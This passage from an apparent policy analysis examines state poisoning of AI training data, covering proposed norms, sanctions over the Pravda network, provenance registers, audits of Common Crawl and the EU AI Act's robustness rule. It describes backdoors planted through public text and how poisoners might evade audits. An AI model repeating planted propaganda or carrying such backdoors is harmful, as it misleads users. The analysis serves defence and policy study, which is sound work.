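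The Mechanism may also lack the experts it would need. States blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, without having to give reasons. According to EU Cyber Direct, many of those blocked were operators and researchers. Their absence is a particular problem for discussing training data, because private companies and nonprofits run most of the crawlers and datasets.

### A norm against poisoning public corpora

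UN members have agreed that they can add norms over time. One specific norm might be that states should not secretly corrupt the text collections that developers around the world share. Governments could then condemn a poisoning operation without first settling whether it violated sovereignty or amounted to coercion. Kurosaki mentions alliances' statements of norms as one way to clarify the law, and a group of allies could adopt such a norm without waiting for consensus at the UN.

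States also have a common interest in clean public data, since poisoning it could damage their own developers' models. Many governments would therefore give up little by promising not to poison it.

One objection to a norm against poisoning training data is that states want to keep the option of doing it. Conti openly recommends poisoning, and governments may be considering it privately. But a norm limited to public corpora would still allow Conti's preferred method, which is to use an agent inside a military programme. Intelligence services would therefore find the norm easier to accept, but it would be less useful to anyone worried about military systems.

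Breaches would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but no one can inspect the web and certify that a government has planted nothing. A state could not prove that it had kept its promise, and a state that suspected a rival of cheating might cheat too. Even when planted text is found, it is difficult to trace to a state.

The most serious objection is that governments could use the norm against ordinary speech. If it were worded broadly, China could accuse Tibetan exiles of poisoning because they publish articles that crawlers collect. Russia, which wants binding rules, also has an official doctrine of protecting its "information sovereignty" (quoted in Kurosaki).

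Limiting the norm to backdoors would avoid most of this problem, because ordinary writers have no reason to teach a model to misbehave in response to a particular cue. However, it would leave out propaganda, the only kind of state text that researchers have found in training data. States could instead agree not to secretly pay for text written to influence models. That might cover a contract like Clock Tower X's, if the company hid its sponsor, without restricting an exile's newspaper. It would still be hard to show that somebody wrote a page for models rather than people, unless a contract stated that purpose.

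A norm against backdoors in public corpora therefore seems the most defensible and the easiest to agree on. No state is known to have planted such a backdoor, so governments could agree to the norm now without having to admit to a violation. For the same reason, it would not change what states are currently doing.

### Which responses need a breach of law

A victim may take countermeasures only if the other state has already broken international law. In Kurosaki's example of the British drone trial, Britain would therefore have no basis for countermeasures unless the poisoning involved force or coercion.

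A victim state might plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act when a state faces a grave and imminent peril. The plea is narrow, and lawyers dispute its scope. A hidden fault in a model is a poor basis for it because the victim can rarely show that harm is imminent.

Even if the breach were clear, the victim would still have to decide what to demand. Deleting the planted pages would not repair a model already trained on them. A list of the planted documents, or the cue that triggers the backdoor, would be more useful. Handing over either would amount to a confession, so the state would probably resist for as long as it could deny responsibility.

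A state can respond in several other ways even if the poisoning did not breach international law. It can expel diplomats without giving a reason. It can generally refuse visas, freeze the assets of private companies and individuals under its own law, and forbid its citizens to do business with them. Its prosecutors can indict foreign officials and contractors, as US prosecutors did with Chinese military officers in 2014.

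An indictment requires a crime under domestic law. A break-in at a developer would qualify, but a false article on the poisoner's own website probably would not. Indictments are therefore better suited to the more intrusive forms of poisoning, and sanctions to propaganda.

Kurosaki sees two weaknesses in these measures. They punish an operation after it happens and do not protect the data. Allies can also act in parallel under their own laws without ever jointly finding the operation unlawful, and any stronger collective response would require that finding.

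A victim might also threaten to poison the other side's data in return. If poisoning is lawful, as Corn and Jensen think it can be, then so is retaliation in kind, and the victim doesn't have to prove a breach of international law. But a threat to poison public text is hard to make credible, because the poisoned text would also endanger the models of the country making the threat.

### Sanctions over the Pravda network

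On 15 July 2025, the EU sanctioned TigerWeb, the company behind the Pravda network, and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, for running the network's sites (European Union, 2026). The stated ground is "coordinated information manipulation and interference". Neither sanctions entry mentions AI, so the EU has punished the company for spreading propaganda, not for poisoning models.

In both entries, the EU connected TigerWeb's work to policies "attributable to the Government of the Russian Federation", but didn't say who commissioned the sites. It could therefore impose sanctions without publicly identifying the client, whom French investigators had failed to find. This makes sanctions easier to use than countermeasures, but also weaker evidence of Russia's responsibility.

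In December 2025 the EU added John Mark Dougan to its sanctions list. He had told Russian officials that promoting their narratives could change AI worldwide. In his listing, the EU accuses him of running fake news sites and spreading invented stories and deepfakes, but doesn't mention any attempt to influence AI models.

Britain has sanctioned many Russian propagandists, including another 56 people and organisations on 11 May 2026. The UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026), which describes its sanctions up to that date, names neither TigerWeb nor the Pravda network. In 2024 the US Justice Department acted against a different Russian operation, Doppelgänger, by seizing web domains that it linked to the Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm behind the operation. Seizing a domain stops crawlers from collecting new pages there, but does not remove pages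 that Common Crawl has already saved.

Some evidence suggests that sanctions disrupt propaganda sites, but not for long. After Britain sanctioned the sites Euromore and Golos in December 2025, both stopped their regular operations. By May 2026 the UK government had sanctioned two new sites, Euroview and Govorit, which it says were designed to continue their work. AI assistants were still citing the Pravda network during Latvia's 2026 election, more than a year after it was sanctioned. TigerWeb, which is based in occupied Crimea, may have little to lose in the EU.

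The EU is trying stronger measures. In November 2026 it added the Social Design Agency and 24 of its staff to the same sanctions list as TigerWeb. It had already sanctioned the agency under other rules in 2023, but this list gives it extra powers, such as banning transactions involving servers and network equipment (Martin, 2026, *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*). The list also includes Stark Industries, a hosting company that the EU accuses of hiding Russian operations from European police. Cutting off European hosting would make propaganda sites more expensive to run, but it would have less effect on the first five Pravda sites aimed at Western countries, which used a server address in Russia.

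Sanctions can also help developers by identifying sites to exclude, as they did for Tilde. Other companies appear less strict, at least in retrieval. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, found that most chatbots still give users access to content from sanctioned Russian state media, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). GDI suggests an exclusion list that is updated as new sites appear, but does not object to a chatbot citing a sanctioned site if the chatbot names the source clearly and adds context.

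The EU created this list to deal with Russia, so it can't use the list against the sites that Israel paid for. In that case, the United States relied on disclosure through its registration rules for foreign agents. These rules leave people free to publish and let readers know who is paying. They are less effective for models, which can repeat a claim without giving its source.

### Making the poison fail

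A state has less reason to plant text if developers are likely to exclude it, or to find and remove it quickly. Technical filters can help, but they are poor at removing fluent falsehoods. Most other proposals would help developers know where their data came from, or require them to check it.

*Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, an article by the British law firm Penningtons, recommends that organisations keep a detailed register of where each dataset came from. If the register included every page's address and collection date, a developer who learned that a page was poisoned could see at once whether it had trained on the page and which of its models were affected. This would shorten the life of a backdoor once its cue became known and make it easier to remove a propaganda site that investigators had exposed. A register offers little protection before the poisoning is discovered,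 because it would not show whether a page was false or who had paid for it.

Penningtons also suggests a maximum age for documents in training data. This would keep developers from training on old pages that nobody has reviewed for years, but it could increase the share of propaganda in the data. The Pravda network published most of its articles after 2023, so an age limit would remove older web text that might dilute them.

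Contracts can make a data supplier responsible for what it sells. The firm recommends warranties of data integrity, rights to audit the supplier, and clear rules on who pays if a poisoned system causes harm. Sherman advises companies to "Know Your Supplier", meaning to check the security of everyone who provides data, models or software. These measures are useful against a break-in at a commercial supplier, but they don't work well for the open web, because Common Crawl gives its archive away and can't guarantee that two billion pages are free of poisoned data.

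### Auditing the shared archives

Many developers draw on Common Crawl's public archive, so a single audit of it could help all of them. Researchers have already shown that this is possible on a small scale by searching for state media and the Pravda network's articles. A permanent audit could repeat such searches for each new crawl and publish a list of suspect pages. Developers could then leave those pages out of their training data, and Common Crawl would not have to alter its files.

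Such a list would work best against propaganda from known sources, and even then only partly. Other sites often copy state media, so auditors would have to search for copied text as well as web addresses. They would also need rules about what belongs on the list. A government that controlled the list could add its critics, much as it could misuse a norm against poisoning. The danger would be smaller if auditors published their evidence and let each developer make the final choice.

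Backdoors are harder to audit for, because auditors don't know the cue in advance. They could look for unusual wording that appears on many unrelated pages, but a careful poisoner might avoid such a pattern. A public audit would also show poisoners which of their pages had gone unnoticed. Still, a state that plants a backdoor has to wait months or years for it to become useful, and regular audits would give auditors many chances to find it in the meantime. The prospect of discovery should therefore discourage states that want a reliable weapon more than states that want to spread a story.

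### The EU's robustness rule

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand poisoning attacks, as Kurosaki notes. It calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

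The rule gives developers a reason to prepare for backdoors by keeping records, testing their models and planning for retraining. But no reliable test for backdoors exists yet, so the rule is more likely to stop crude poisoning and break-ins than a well-hidden backdoor.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems would do very little against propaganda. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by what people use them for, and a general chatbot that answers questions about a war does not usually qualify. Penningtons points out that a separate part of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their sources of training data. If the disclosures are detailed enough, they could help researchers find out whether a company trains on state media, but this requirement does not oblige the company to remove any.

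The Act can cover a company with no office in the EU, such as a British one, if clients in the EU use its system's output. But the Act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, so its robustness rule would not protect the targeting and planning systems that a state preparing for war would most want to poison.
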